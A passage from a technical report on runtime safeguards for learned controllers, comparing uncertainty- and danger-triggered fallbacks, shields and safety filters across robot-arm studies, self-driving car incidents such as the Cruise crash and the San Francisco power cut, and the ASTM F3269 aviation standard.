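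A shared cause of failure can remove most of the benefit of a fallback. Suppose the policy fails in 1% of runs and the fallback fails in 1% of takeovers. Both fail in one run in 10,000 if the failures are independent, but could fail in as many as one in 100 if ice causes both failures.

### SEVI: acting on either signal

Some recent systems measure both danger and uncertainty. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) tested this combination on a robot arm that was still learning its task by trial and error. Before the arm carries out each action, a second network, the safety critic, estimates both the risk of a future safety violation, giving later violations less weight, and the epistemic uncertainty of that estimate.

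The critic gets both from a single pass. Besides the risk, it outputs three numbers that give the uncertainty:

uncertainty = β / (ν(α − 1))

Here ν is the amount of evidence behind the risk estimate, and α and β describe how noisy the data are. If α is 3 and β is 1, the uncertainty falls from 0.5 to 0.05 as ν rises from 1 to 10. The calculation took 2.6 milliseconds on the real robot's computer, compared with 8.2 milliseconds for an ensemble.

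A recovery policy takes over if an action's estimated risk or uncertainty reaches its threshold. On the real robot, the thresholds were 0.65 for risk and 0.45 for uncertainty, so an action with a risk of 0.2 would trigger recovery if its uncertainty was 0.5. The learned policy regains control once it proposes an action that is below both thresholds.

SEVI measures the critic's uncertainty, whereas the fallbacks discussed earlier mostly use the policy's. At the lamp post, where the delivery robot's policy proposes left and right equally often, a critic that has learned both are safe would not intervene. If the policy confidently steers the robot towards a wall, the critic can trigger recovery because it predicts a collision or because it has too little evidence to judge.

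Shithil and Liu used two simulated tasks and one real task, in which a Franka arm had to plug a USB connector into a motherboard without pressing too hard or touching protected areas. Each method had three separate three-hour training sessions on the real arm. The table shows the final success rate, followed by the average number of unsafe events during training.

| Trigger for recovery | Pull out a block (simulated) | Fit a nut on a peg (simulated) | Plug in USB (real) | Total unsafe events |
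|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67%, 270 | 52%, 450 | 71%, 56 | 776 |
| Risk only | 77%, 234 | 63%, 360 | 66%, 32 | 626 |
| Risk or uncertainty | 81%, 154 | 67%, 310 | 83%, 15 | 479 |

On the real arm, adding uncertainty to the risk test roughly halved unsafe events and raised success by 17 percentage points. The improvement was similar with two kinds of recovery behaviour.

Shithil and Liu also tested a trigger that used uncertainty alone. Across the three tasks, the combined trigger had 31.1% fewer unsafe events, which implies about 695 events for uncertainty alone. That is more than with risk alone and only 10% fewer than with no recovery. Most of these events occurred in the simulated tasks, so the total is weak evidence about the real arm, but it suggests that uncertainty is more useful when added to a danger signal than when it replaces one.

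The combined trigger still left 15 unsafe events in each three-hour session. When distracting objects or rearranged cables made the USB task unfamiliar, the critic detected only 57% of unsafe runs. Shithil and Liu acknowledge that SEVI cannot guarantee safety and that control may switch repeatedly early in training.

The recovery policy also depends on the critic, because it learned from 200 human demonstrations of recovery on the real arm with a reward for reaching states that the critic rates as low-risk. If the critic wrongly rates a dangerous state as safe, it may fail to trigger recovery there and may also have trained the recovery policy to move towards that state. Staying close to the human demonstrations limits this problem but does not remove it.

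### Treating an uncertain future as a failure

SEVI intervenes when the evidence about the proposed action is already weak. UNISafe, the system presented in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), plans further ahead so that the robot avoids such situations. It uses a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a short description of the scene and predicts how each action will change it.

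A world model can make absurd predictions about situations absent from its training data. In one example, a simulated car had to avoid an area that no car had entered during training. The model predicted that if the car drove in, it would jump to a safe place elsewhere. A filter that relied on this prediction would have allowed the car to enter.

The predicted scene looked normal, so checking whether it resembled the training data would not reveal the error. UNISafe instead measures how much several networks disagree about the result of an action in a given state. In a test with the simulated car, this method distinguished safe from unsafe states with a balanced accuracy of 94%, compared with 78% for a method that checked only the predicted state.

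UNISafe combines known dangers and uncertainty in one safety margin:

margin = min(ℓ, κ(ε − u))

Here ℓ comes from a classifier trained on examples of failure, and is negative when it detects one. The uncertainty is u, its threshold is ε, and κ is a positive constant. Suppose ℓ is 0.6, κ is 1, ε is 0.5 and u is 0.8. The classifier detects no failure, but the margin is −0.3, so the system counts the state as a failure.

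The system then works backwards from these failures, as the software for the water-tank shield does. Leaving out a discount factor used in training, the safety value of a state is

V(now) = min(margin now, the highest V(next) that any action can reach)

A state with no safe way out also gets a negative value, so the filter intervenes while a predictable way out remains. This addresses both the timing and intervention premises. A simple uncertainty trigger activates only after the uncertainty score is high.

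Seo and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. They ran each version from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and epistemic uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
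| Known failures and mixed uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Counting uncertain futures as failures reduced real failures by a third, but the filter overrode the policy five times as often. A score that mixed epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty prevented slightly more failures, but more than a quarter of runs went unfinished because the robot also avoided situations that were merely noisy.

Another experiment used a real arm to remove blocks from a Jenga tower. The arm replayed the actions from 50 attempts in which the tower had fallen. The tower fell again in 82% of replays when the filter covered only known failures, and in 8% when the filter also covered uncertain ones. This is strong evidence that the filter can block bad actions, but the recorded actions could not react to the filter's corrections as a learned policy would have.

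The Jenga demonstrations are relevant to several of the five cases. When the researchers changed the colour of the target block, the uncertainty stayed below the threshold and the filter kept working, as it should in a harmless but unfamiliar room. When they altered the images much more, even the filter's own fallback action exceeded the uncertainty threshold, and the system halted. Checking the fallback's uncertainty could also detect some fallbacks that fail for the same reason as the policy. Halting is reasonable for an arm beside a Jenga tower, but it would not help a delivery robot already sliding on ice.

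UNISafe might even handle the water and the laptop if its training data included labelled spills, because its classifier learns from examples of failure rather than a written rule. Without such examples, it would handle the spill only if the world model could not predict it.

The method's statistical guarantee covers only false alarms on familiar data, not the robot's safety. Seo and colleagues warn that a world model can be wrong even where the networks agree, and that the robot must start in a safe, familiar state. In the car simulation, including uncertainty raised the share of safe runs from 63% to 82% when the car started facing the obstacle. Across all safe starting positions, 98% of runs were safe without it and 97% with it, so the benefit appeared only in the difficult starts.

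### Putting uncertainty into the proof

Goodall's shield models the robot's motion with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives each prediction a standard deviation, which is larger where the training data are sparse. The shield does not use a separate uncertainty threshold.

1. The shield starts from the current state and predicts the result of taking the policy's next action once.
2. It then predicts where the backup controller would take the robot over a fixed number of further steps.
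3. Around each predicted state, it draws a region large enough to contain the true state with very high probability. Uncertainty at one step carries over to the next.
4. It accepts the policy's action only if all these regions avoid failure and the last lies inside a set where the backup can keep the robot safe indefinitely. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

Suppose the delivery robot is predicted to stop 0.3 m before an obstacle, and the permitted risk is one in 100,000 per step. For a normal distribution, that requires a margin of 4.26 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 0.05 m, the margin is 0.21 m and the shield accepts the action. If the standard deviation is 0.1 m, the margin is 0.43 m and the backup takes over.

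The same uncertainty makes no difference when the obstacle is 15 m away. The shield therefore handles the harmless, unfamiliar room better than a fixed uncertainty threshold does, because it responds to uncertainty only when that uncertainty could affect whether the robot stays safe.

Goodall proves that the risk over a whole run is at most the sum of the risks permitted at each step. A robot that decides ten times a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour. With a permitted risk of one in 100,000 per step, its probability of staying safe for the hour is only guaranteed to be at least 64%. Guaranteeing 99.9% would require a per-step risk of about one in 36 million, which widens the margin from 4.26 to about 5.4 standard deviations.

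The wider margin takes no extra computation. Checking actions by simulating random futures would be much slower. By a formula that Goodall quotes, even a risk of one in 100,000 would take about 460,000 simulations per decision for 99% confidence. (The paper says 46,000, which is the answer for one in 10,000.)

However, the proof assumes that the predicted states follow a normal distribution closely enough. At a risk of one in 36 million, the guarantee depends on events too rare for ordinary testing to check this assumption. The proof also requires the model's predicted uncertainty to be large enough to cover its errors, and early in training it was not.

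The shield could still fail on ice. Its Gaussian process becomes less certain when the robot's state and action are far from the training data. If the state includes only position and speed, driving at 2 m/s on ice gives the model the same input as driving at 2 m/s on dry pavement. The model would predict normal braking with low uncertainty until it had learned from data collected on the ice. The proof also assumes that sensor noise follows a known distribution, and rain on a lens may violate that assumption.

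The shield's calculations become demanding above about 20 state dimensions, so the method suits robots with a compact state description better than policies that work directly from images.

### Ranking actions before shielding them

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* describes a system in which uncertainty affects which action the robot chooses but cannot trigger the fallback. A VLA model, a planner and a library of prepared skills propose up to 16 short action sequences. A world model predicts the results over the next two seconds and estimates the chances that the robot will make progress, collide, get stuck or fail, along with the uncertainty of the prediction.

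The system turns these estimates into a penalty for each sequence. In the experiments, it weighted collision probability by 0.5 and uncertainty by 0.3. Suppose two sequences are otherwise equal. The first has a collision probability of 0.10 and an uncertainty of 0.1, which adds 0.08 to its penalty. The second has a collision probability of 0.05 but an uncertainty of 0.5, which adds 0.175. The system chooses the first, even though its predicted collision risk is twice as high.

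A shield with no learned parts then applies eight checks, including collisions, joint limits, stability and stopping distance. The robot starts the lowest-cost sequence that passes all of them. If none passes, it tries the fallbacks described earlier in order. A learned estimate can never make the shield accept a sequence it would otherwise reject.

The system was tested on simulated household tasks, with 600 runs of each version.

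| Version | Succeeded | Collided | Got stuck | Fallback rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 54% | 18% | 12% | 0% |
| Shield only | 55% | 4% | 17% | 11% |
| Ranking only | 59% | 9% | 10% | 0% |
| Ranking and shield | 62% | 3% | 9% | 8% |

Most of the demonstrated safety benefit came from the shield. Adding it to the ranking cut collisions from 9% to 3%, a difference far too large to be chance, though the gain in the success rate was not statistically significant. Adding the ranking to the shield raised the success rate by 7 percentage points and nearly halved the share of runs in which the robot got stuck, but it lowered collisions only from 4% to 3%, which could easily be chance.

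In the paper, the collision predictor was also trained to output probabilities that match how often collisions happen. Without this step, it ranked actions almost as well (an AUROC of 0.87 instead of 0.88), but the average gap between predicted and actual collision rates grew from 4 to 14 percentage points. A predictor can therefore rank actions well even when its probabilities are too inaccurate for setting a threshold.

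The paper also reports that the predictor missed 14% of collisions and a competing one missed 21% "at matched recall". This result is harder to interpret because recall is the share of collisions detected, so two predictors with the same recall must miss the same share. The threshold was set on one set of data and misses were measured on another, so the recall did not stay matched.

Computing the ranking on the delivery robot took a median of 590 milliseconds, during which the robot would travel 1.2 m. The shield took 14 milliseconds. The system therefore runs the ranking in the background and uses the latest result, while the shield checks every action.

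In an unfamiliar but harmless room, all the proposed sequences may be about equally uncertain. The penalty then raises their costs by similar amounts, so their ranking stays the same and the robot keeps moving. But the robot can also keep moving when rain corrupts the camera, even though that may be dangerous, because the shield still accepts sequences that look safe on its faulty map. This can happen even if uncertainty rises for every sequence. Stopping the robot would require a separate rule that triggers the fallback when even the best sequence is too uncertain.

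## Evidence from cars on public roads

Most of the results so far come from simulations and laboratory robots. Self-driving cars have been used far more outside the laboratory, but the companies that run them publish little about what makes a car override its learned planner. The names these companies give their safety systems can also be misleading, so it is best to classify each system by what triggers it.

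### SafetyNet: a shield with "fallback" in its name

*SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) describes a car that drove through downtown San Francisco, controlled by a neural network trained on 300 hours of human driving. The network outputs a trajectory, the path and speed the car should follow over the next few seconds. A rule-based "fallback layer" checks the trajectory before the car follows it.

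1. It checks that acceleration, steering and other movements stay within set limits.
2. It checks traffic rules, such as stopping at red lights, giving way and staying on the road.
3. It compares the trajectory with the predicted positions of other road users and requires a minimum distance and time gap.
4. If the trajectory passes, the car follows it. Otherwise the layer generates alternatives that hold a speed, keep a distance or brake to a stop. It discards those that fail the same checks and picks the one closest to the network's trajectory.

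This layer is a shield because it checks every trajectory against rules, regardless of the network's uncertainty. It is also nearly a safety filter, but it chooses from a limited set of alternatives, so it might miss a smaller change that would also be safe.

Later papers describe similar designs under other names. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) groups SafetyNet with systems that use handwritten rules to check or constrain a learned planner. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) presents a "guard" that replaces an unsafe driving command with the closest safe one. The paper contrasts the guard with shielding, which it takes to mean constraining actions during training. Under this report's definitions, the guard is a safety filter.

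Vitelli and colleagues tested SafetyNet in simulation on 80 hours of recorded driving that the network had not trained on. The table shows events per 1,000 miles.

| Event | Network alone | With the fallback layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close call | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Overly passive driving | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The layer prevented 95% of collisions. It also made passive driving 29.5% more common. Driving counted as passive when the car fell behind the human driver in the recording and was moving at least 5 m/s slower. Networks trained on less than 50 hours of driving collided much more often on their own, but with the layer their collision rates were also close to zero, so most of the safety came from the layer.

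Even so, 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles is about 55 a year for a car that drives 12,000 miles annually. Some of these would be harmless in reality, because the simulation counted coming within 5 cm of an obstacle or the edge of the road as a collision. But the test was easier than real driving in one respect, because the simulated streets contained only what the recording car's perception system had detected. The shield never had to deal with an obstacle that the sensors had missed.

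Unlike the shields described earlier, SafetyNet checks only whether the current plan looks safe, not whether a safe action will still exist afterwards. In one failure, SafetyNet accepted a trajectory that took the car close to the line separating it from oncoming traffic. An oncoming vehicle then suddenly changed speed, and the replacement trajectory could not keep a comfortable distance from it.

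SafetyNet drove more than 150 miles on the road with safety drivers on board, and the fallback layer was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time. The layer also replaces trajectories that break comfort limits, so this percentage does not show how often the network would otherwise have crashed. The distance was too short to measure safety. At the simulated rate of 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, a car would have about a 50% chance of driving 150 miles without a collision.

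### Two driving systems in one Mercedes

The Mercedes CLA has a driver-assistance system, built with Nvidia, that runs two complete driving systems side by side. The learned one uses Alpamayo, Nvidia's VLA model for driving. The other is a "classical" system whose decisions engineers can trace step by step. In October 2026, La Rocco reported in *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin* that the system had already launched in China and North America and would reach Germany at the end of the year.

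Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, explained the design at the CES technology show in January 2026. According to Rev's transcript, he said "nobody knows" whether the learned system is safe "until you drive it forever". A "policy and safety evaluator" therefore decides which system drives. Alpamayo drives if the evaluator is "very confident" that it can do so safely. Otherwise, control goes back to the classical system.

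This sounds like an uncertainty-triggered fallback, but Huang did not explain what the evaluator measures. Other accounts describe the choice differently.

| Account | How the car chooses | What this would make it |
|---|---|---|
| Huang's talk | The classical system drives when the evaluator lacks confidence | An uncertainty-triggered fallback |
| heise online's *On the road in the Mercedes CLA with Level 2++* | The classical system checks the learned system's driving | A shield, if it can block or replace a manoeuvre |
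| RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) | The car picks the safest and most comfortable path | A ranking of the two systems' proposals |
| A test ride by Quartz | The car runs ten short simulations and acts when eight agree | A test of uncertainty |

These accounts may describe different parts of the same software, and three of them are journalists' summaries. If the Quartz account is right, the ten simulations could all make the same mistake, as the networks in an ensemble can.

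None of the accounts includes a switching rate. RoboHorizon cites Nvidia's Sarah Tariq only as saying that the chosen path usually comes from the learned system. Mercedes told heise online that the system made the correct decision 90% of the time in a pre-launch test in Stuttgart, but that figure is about how often a human driver would have had to step in, not how often the car switched between its two systems.

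Research prototypes can be documented more openly. *SAH-Drive* (2025), which combines a rule-based and a learned planner in simulation, reports that the learned planner was active 6.70% of the time in an ordinary scenario and 43.33% in an unusual one. *SAH-Drive* relies more on its learned planner when conditions are unusual, which is the reverse of the arrangement Huang described.

The right choice depends on which planner better handles rare situations, which may be missing from both the rules and the learned planner's training data. Huang presented Alpamayo's ability to reason as the way to handle such situations. If the evaluator's confidence drops in them, the car will switch to the classical system when Alpamayo is supposed to be most useful.

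The classical system has its own perception software, so it can detect a pedestrian that Alpamayo misses, but both systems presumably depend on the same cameras and radar.

The human driver is a third safeguard. The CLA's system is "Level 2", which means the driver must supervise it at all times and remains responsible. A low crash rate would therefore partly reflect how well drivers supervise the car.

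### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo, which runs driverless robotaxis, described its software in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* in December 2025. A learned model on the car generates trajectories, and "a separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" verifies them.

The layer is a shield like SafetyNet's if it blocks or replaces trajectories that fail its checks, but it would be a runtime monitor if it only reported problems to another part of the software. Waymo does not disclose what the layer checks, whether it uses written rules or another network, what the car does after a rejection, or how often the layer rejects a trajectory.

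It is also unclear how independent the layer is from the learned model. The model that generates trajectories also produces "signals for trajectory validation" and a list of the objects around the car. If the layer has no other source of information, it will miss any object that the model misses.

### The Cruise crash

A driverless car that cannot continue its trip tries to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state such as being parked at the kerb. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the name is misleading, because the condition must reduce the risk of a crash but need not be the least risky option available. In October 2023, a robotaxi seriously injured a pedestrian while trying to reach a minimal risk condition.

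A human-driven Nissan hit a woman on a crossing in San Francisco and threw her into the lane of a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Koopman reconstructed what happened next from investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned.

| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian in the next lane |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
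| −0.41 | The robotaxi predicts a collision |
| −0.25 | It sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph and wrongly identifies a side impact |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop on top of her |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again to pull over |
| 5.8 | It detects that a wheel is slipping and begins to slow down |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet |

The investigators found that the robotaxi could have avoided the collision by braking when she entered its lane, even allowing for the delay before the brakes respond. Instead, it sped up slightly. It was moving at 18.4 mph (8.2 m/s) when she entered the lane, and she was 6.6 m away. Since stopping distance is v²/(2a), stopping in 6.6 m takes a deceleration of 5.2 m/s², which ordinary cars can exceed on a dry road.

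The second failure was the pull-over, which was triggered by a detected collision rather than an uncertainty score. The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and pulling over would have been reasonable after a side impact. With someone under the car, it was far more dangerous than staying still. It was also unnecessary, because the robotaxi was already in the lane next to the kerb. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that an error in the car's estimated location kept it from detecting this.

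Remote operators connected within five seconds of the impact and could see what had happened, but the robotaxi had already started moving again, only a twentieth of a second after stopping. The wheel-slip check eventually ended the manoeuvre, which could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. The check detected that the car was not moving as it should, without detecting the pedestrian.

Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars. Krisher (2023) reports that the updated software keeps a car stationary in similar cases. Koopman recommends that a car wait for remote assistance after a collision and not move until it has located every vulnerable road user, including anyone underneath it.

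A later Waymo crash followed that pattern. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child and stopped in its lane. A remote operator called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb. The child had minor injuries.

### The San Francisco power cut

Waiting for a human avoids mistakes like Cruise's, but it can cause other problems when many cars wait at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote operator a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer.

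Waymo's cars are the clearest example of an uncertainty-triggered fallback on public roads. In a filing to California's regulator, Waymo (2026) said that its cars wait to handle "uncertainty cautiously". It did not describe how the cars measure uncertainty or how much uncertainty makes them wait.

The cars coped for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above the usual level and operators took longer to answer. Some cars waited at dark intersections for a reply, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

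Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. Not all of the stops were at dark traffic lights, and Waymo adds that some cars may not have needed the help they received. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day. Even if every long stop was at a dark light, most crossings did not involve one.

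The stops still had serious effects. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of which had caused the power cut. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's line for emergency services 31 times and once waited 53 minutes.

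Such a system can become overloaded if cars start needing help more often. Suppose a fleet has 800 cars and 20 remote operators, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. The operators can answer 40 requests a minute. If each car needs help once an hour, they are busy a third of the time. Now suppose a power cut makes each car need help after every five minutes of driving. At 40 answers a minute, each of the 800 cars gets one every 20 minutes, so it waits 15 minutes for every five it drives. Waymo's real numbers may be very different. SFCTA reports that the company declined to disclose how many operators it has per car.

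The earlier formula assumes a fixed penalty for deferring. In a power cut, each request also lengthens the wait for the other cars, so the penalty grows as more cars defer. A threshold that works well for one car can therefore be too cautious for a fleet.

Waymo has since added an alert that warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and the company can now tell its cars that a whole region has lost power. The cars then no longer need to ask for help at dark signals, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This should prevent the backlog, but it removes a human check at intersections where some drivers may not stop.

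A mass stop can also happen without an uncertainty trigger. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu froze in Wuhan. Gioino (2026) reports that some stopped on elevated roads and that passengers were stuck for up to two hours. Caixin Global (2026) attributes the event to a suspected system failure that triggered safety stops. There were minor collisions but no injuries. Stopping may have been sensible for each car alone, but it was not sensible for a hundred cars to stop at once on busy roads.

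### When the human gives the wrong answer

A remote operator can also make a mistake. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with no passengers stopped for a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. In *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the NTSB reports that the car sent a remote operator the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The operator replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop signs were still out, but nobody was hurt.

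The trigger worked here, because the car detected that it needed help and had already stopped safely. The fallback failed because the operator made a mistake. A rule requiring the car to stay stopped for any possible school bus would have made that mistake harmless, but the car might then have waited behind parked buses for no reason.

In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 cars to update how they respond to school buses. In November 2026, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, began investigating whether the update had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the update. The update therefore did not solve the problem, but it may still have helped. Nearly a year had passed since the update, and the number of incidents also depends on how many miles the cars drove near school buses.

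### What a crash rate measures

Waymo says that its cars have driven well over 100 million miles without a human driver and have had less than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers would have had. If this is right, it is strong evidence that the whole system is safer than human drivers in that respect. But the crash rate depends on the learned planner, the sensors, the remote operators and the choice of roads as well as the validation layer, so it is not evidence that the validation layer works.

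A fleet's crash rate alone doesn't show how much the fleet relies on its shield. Suppose a fleet has one serious crash every 10 million miles. Its planner might make a mistake every 10,000 miles that would cause a serious crash if uncaught, with a shield that catches 99.9% of these mistakes. Or the planner might make such a mistake only once every 10 million miles, with a shield that catches none. Removing the shield would make serious crashes 1,000 times as frequent in the first case and have no effect in the second.

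Crash rates also leave out much of the harm a fallback can do, such as delaying an ambulance, and they can leave out dangerous driving. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes in eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November 2026 and in three more on 9 November. There were no collisions or injuries, so none would appear in a crash rate. California nevertheless banned Waymo from its freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard" because of the danger to construction workers.

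Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars over the closed lanes and has stopped driving on freeways for now. It is unclear why the existing safeguards failed. The validation layer may have had no rule about closed lanes, or the cars may not have recognised that the lanes were closed. In either case, an uncertainty trigger could have stopped the cars, but only if the closures had made the software uncertain.

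Incident reports help identify such failures, but they rarely show how often a safeguard succeeds, because crashes that a shield prevents usually go unreported. To measure a shield's contribution, engineers have to compare the same system with and without it. Doing this on public roads would be unethical, but Vitelli and colleagues did it in simulation. Waymo and Nvidia both have large simulators and could run the same comparison, but their descriptions of these safety systems don't include any such results.

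## Evidence from aircraft and legged robots

Crash statistics from ordinary driving are weak evidence of how much a safeguard contributes. Flight-test engineers can test this more directly by deliberately making the main controller misbehave, for instance by using a badly trained network or a pilot who tries to break the limits.

### The ASTM standard for runtime assurance

Aviation software normally needs evidence that it does what its requirements describe and nothing else. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, explains that developers cannot produce this evidence for a neural network because nothing in its code can be traced back to a requirement. The standards body ASTM offers an alternative in *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, which lets designers surround such software with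 parts they can verify. ASTM wrote the standard for drones but allows for its use on crewed aircraft.

1. The "complex function" is the controller that nobody can fully verify. It can be a neural network, a commercial autopilot or a human.
2. An input manager checks the sensor data, for example by comparing independent measurements with each other.
3. A safety monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour, the controller's output or both with a trigger threshold.
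4. When the threshold is crossed, a switch passes control to a recovery function, which is the fallback controller.
5. The monitor can return control once the behaviour is acceptable again.

The threshold lies inside a second limit, the "predefined bounds", and the system has failed if the aircraft crosses that limit. Suppose an aircraft must stay within 10 m of a taxiway's centreline and the threshold is 6 m. If it drifts sideways at 1 m/s, it reaches the bound 4 seconds after crossing the threshold. Detection, switching and recovery must all happen within those 4 seconds, and F3269 requires designers to quantify each delay.

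Designers also have to work out where the protection applies. The standard defines this coverage as

D_RTA = (D_RF1 ∪ D_RF2 ∪ …) ∩ (D_M1 ∪ D_M2 ∪ …)

Each D_RF is the set of conditions in which one recovery function works, and each D_M is the same for one monitor. If the delivery robot's only monitor needs daylight and its only fallback needs dry pavement, the two together cover only dry pavement in daylight. The robot may not operate in other conditions until someone adds a monitor or fallback that extends the coverage to them.

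F3269's requirements suit a trigger based on danger better than one based on uncertainty, though it does not prescribe a particular trigger. The threshold has to come from the predefined bounds, and the monitor has to detect behaviour that will take the aircraft out of its safe state. An uncertainty score can't do that alone, so it would probably have to be one of several monitors.

The recovery function may use only data that the input manager has checked. Similarly, Fallback-Safe MPC requires the backup plan to work without the camera.

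The standard is also meant to make the complex function easier to update after certification, which could matter a great deal for a network that engineers retrain often. However, the monitor, switch and fallback become harder to build. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269* that these parts need the same level of assurance as the complex function would have needed. If a network failure could destroy the aircraft, all three have to meet the strictest level.

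Cofer also asks whether engineers can always find a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. They probably can for steering along a painted line. But for a task such as recognising any obstacle on a runway, the monitor might itself have to be a large network.

The standard recommends but does not require that designers prevent rapid switching and set an acceptable false-alarm rate. It also advises against using runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed controller.

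### Tests and service records

The table compares six systems that follow this general pattern. Three protect learned controllers, and the other three protect a conventional autopilot or a pilot.

| System | Main controller | Trigger | Backup | Extent of testing | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Neural network | Predicted deviation from the centreline | Slow down or stop | Selected examples | Research demonstration |
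| Collision avoidance | Neural network | A plan that brings two aircraft too close | A second planner | Four kinds of scenario | Flight test |
| Spacecraft inspection | Neural networks | A barrier function | A corrected command | 9 runs, 6 with the filter on | Laboratory drones |
| NASA drone | Commercial autopilot | Several hazards, including poor navigation | Hover or land | 54 flights with live interventions | Supervised trial |
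| Guardrails | Pilot | Closeness to a limit | A turn at constant altitude | 14 tests in 5 flights | Supervised trial |
| Automatic ground-collision avoidance | Pilot | Predicted impact with the ground | Roll level and pull up | In service since about 2014 | Routine service |

Danger is the main trigger in all six. Uncertainty has a part in two of them, the taxiing system and the NASA drone.

### A taxiing network with four monitors

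Cofer's taxiing system uses a network to estimate, from camera images, how far the aircraft is from the centreline. According to Collins Aerospace, which led the work with three partners, the team built the system on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform as part of a US military research programme.

Three of the monitors estimate the same distance without a neural network:

- The GPS monitor adds up the aircraft's measured velocity over time. It is the preferred source.
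- The vision monitor finds the painted line with conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over when GPS is missing or less accurate, and it also corrects the GPS monitor's position.
- The inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations. It is the last resort, used only when the other two are unavailable.

The order makes sense because small errors accumulate. A constant error of 0.01 m/s² in the measured acceleration produces a position error of 0.5 m after 10 seconds and 18 m after a minute. The inertial monitor could therefore cover a short gap but not a long taxi.

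A selector uses the monitor whose estimate currently has the highest confidence. If the predicted deviation is too large, the system slows or stops the aircraft. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate. It also avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway, where a stationary aircraft is a hazard to others.

The fourth monitor measures whether the camera image resembles the network's training data. Danger triggers the intervention, and this monitor then helps the system decide when the aircraft can resume after slowing down or halting. The system treats low uncertainty as evidence that it can return control to the network. This addresses a weakness of switches that rely only on physical conditions, which can return control to a network that still cannot interpret what the camera sees.

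To test the system, the team trained one network only on morning images and ran it at 4 pm, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In the examples shown, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer does not report how many runs or interventions there were, so the examples show that the architecture can work but not how often it would fail.

The choice of monitors is probably the most useful part of the design. Rain on the lens could cause errors in both the network and the vision monitor at once, but it would not affect the inertial monitor.

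Learned taxiing has since been tested on a real aircraft in a supervised trial. Boeing (2025) describes a single-engine Cessna that taxied back and forth on a runway at a NASA site, following digital commands from engineers in a trailer. The pilots on board mostly kept their hands off the controls. Warwick, in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*, reports that the systems used machine learning and that Boeing ran the project with the European Union's aviation regulator to work out what rules such systems should meet.

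### Two planners and a defective network

*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a flight test of the same approach in which the test aircraft had to avoid a second aircraft, the intruder. After an alert, a neural network and a backup planner each proposed a route. The runtime-assurance software predicted the test aircraft's path along each route, compared both paths with the intruder's predicted path, and selected one route.

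This is a shield with replacement, and it depends on predicting the intruder's path correctly. If the intruder turns unexpectedly, both routes may become unsafe, so the system also replans during the encounter.

The demonstrations covered encounters from various directions, a moving storm cell, repeated replanning and a network the team had deliberately made defective. Cofer does not report how many flights there were or how often the backup took control.

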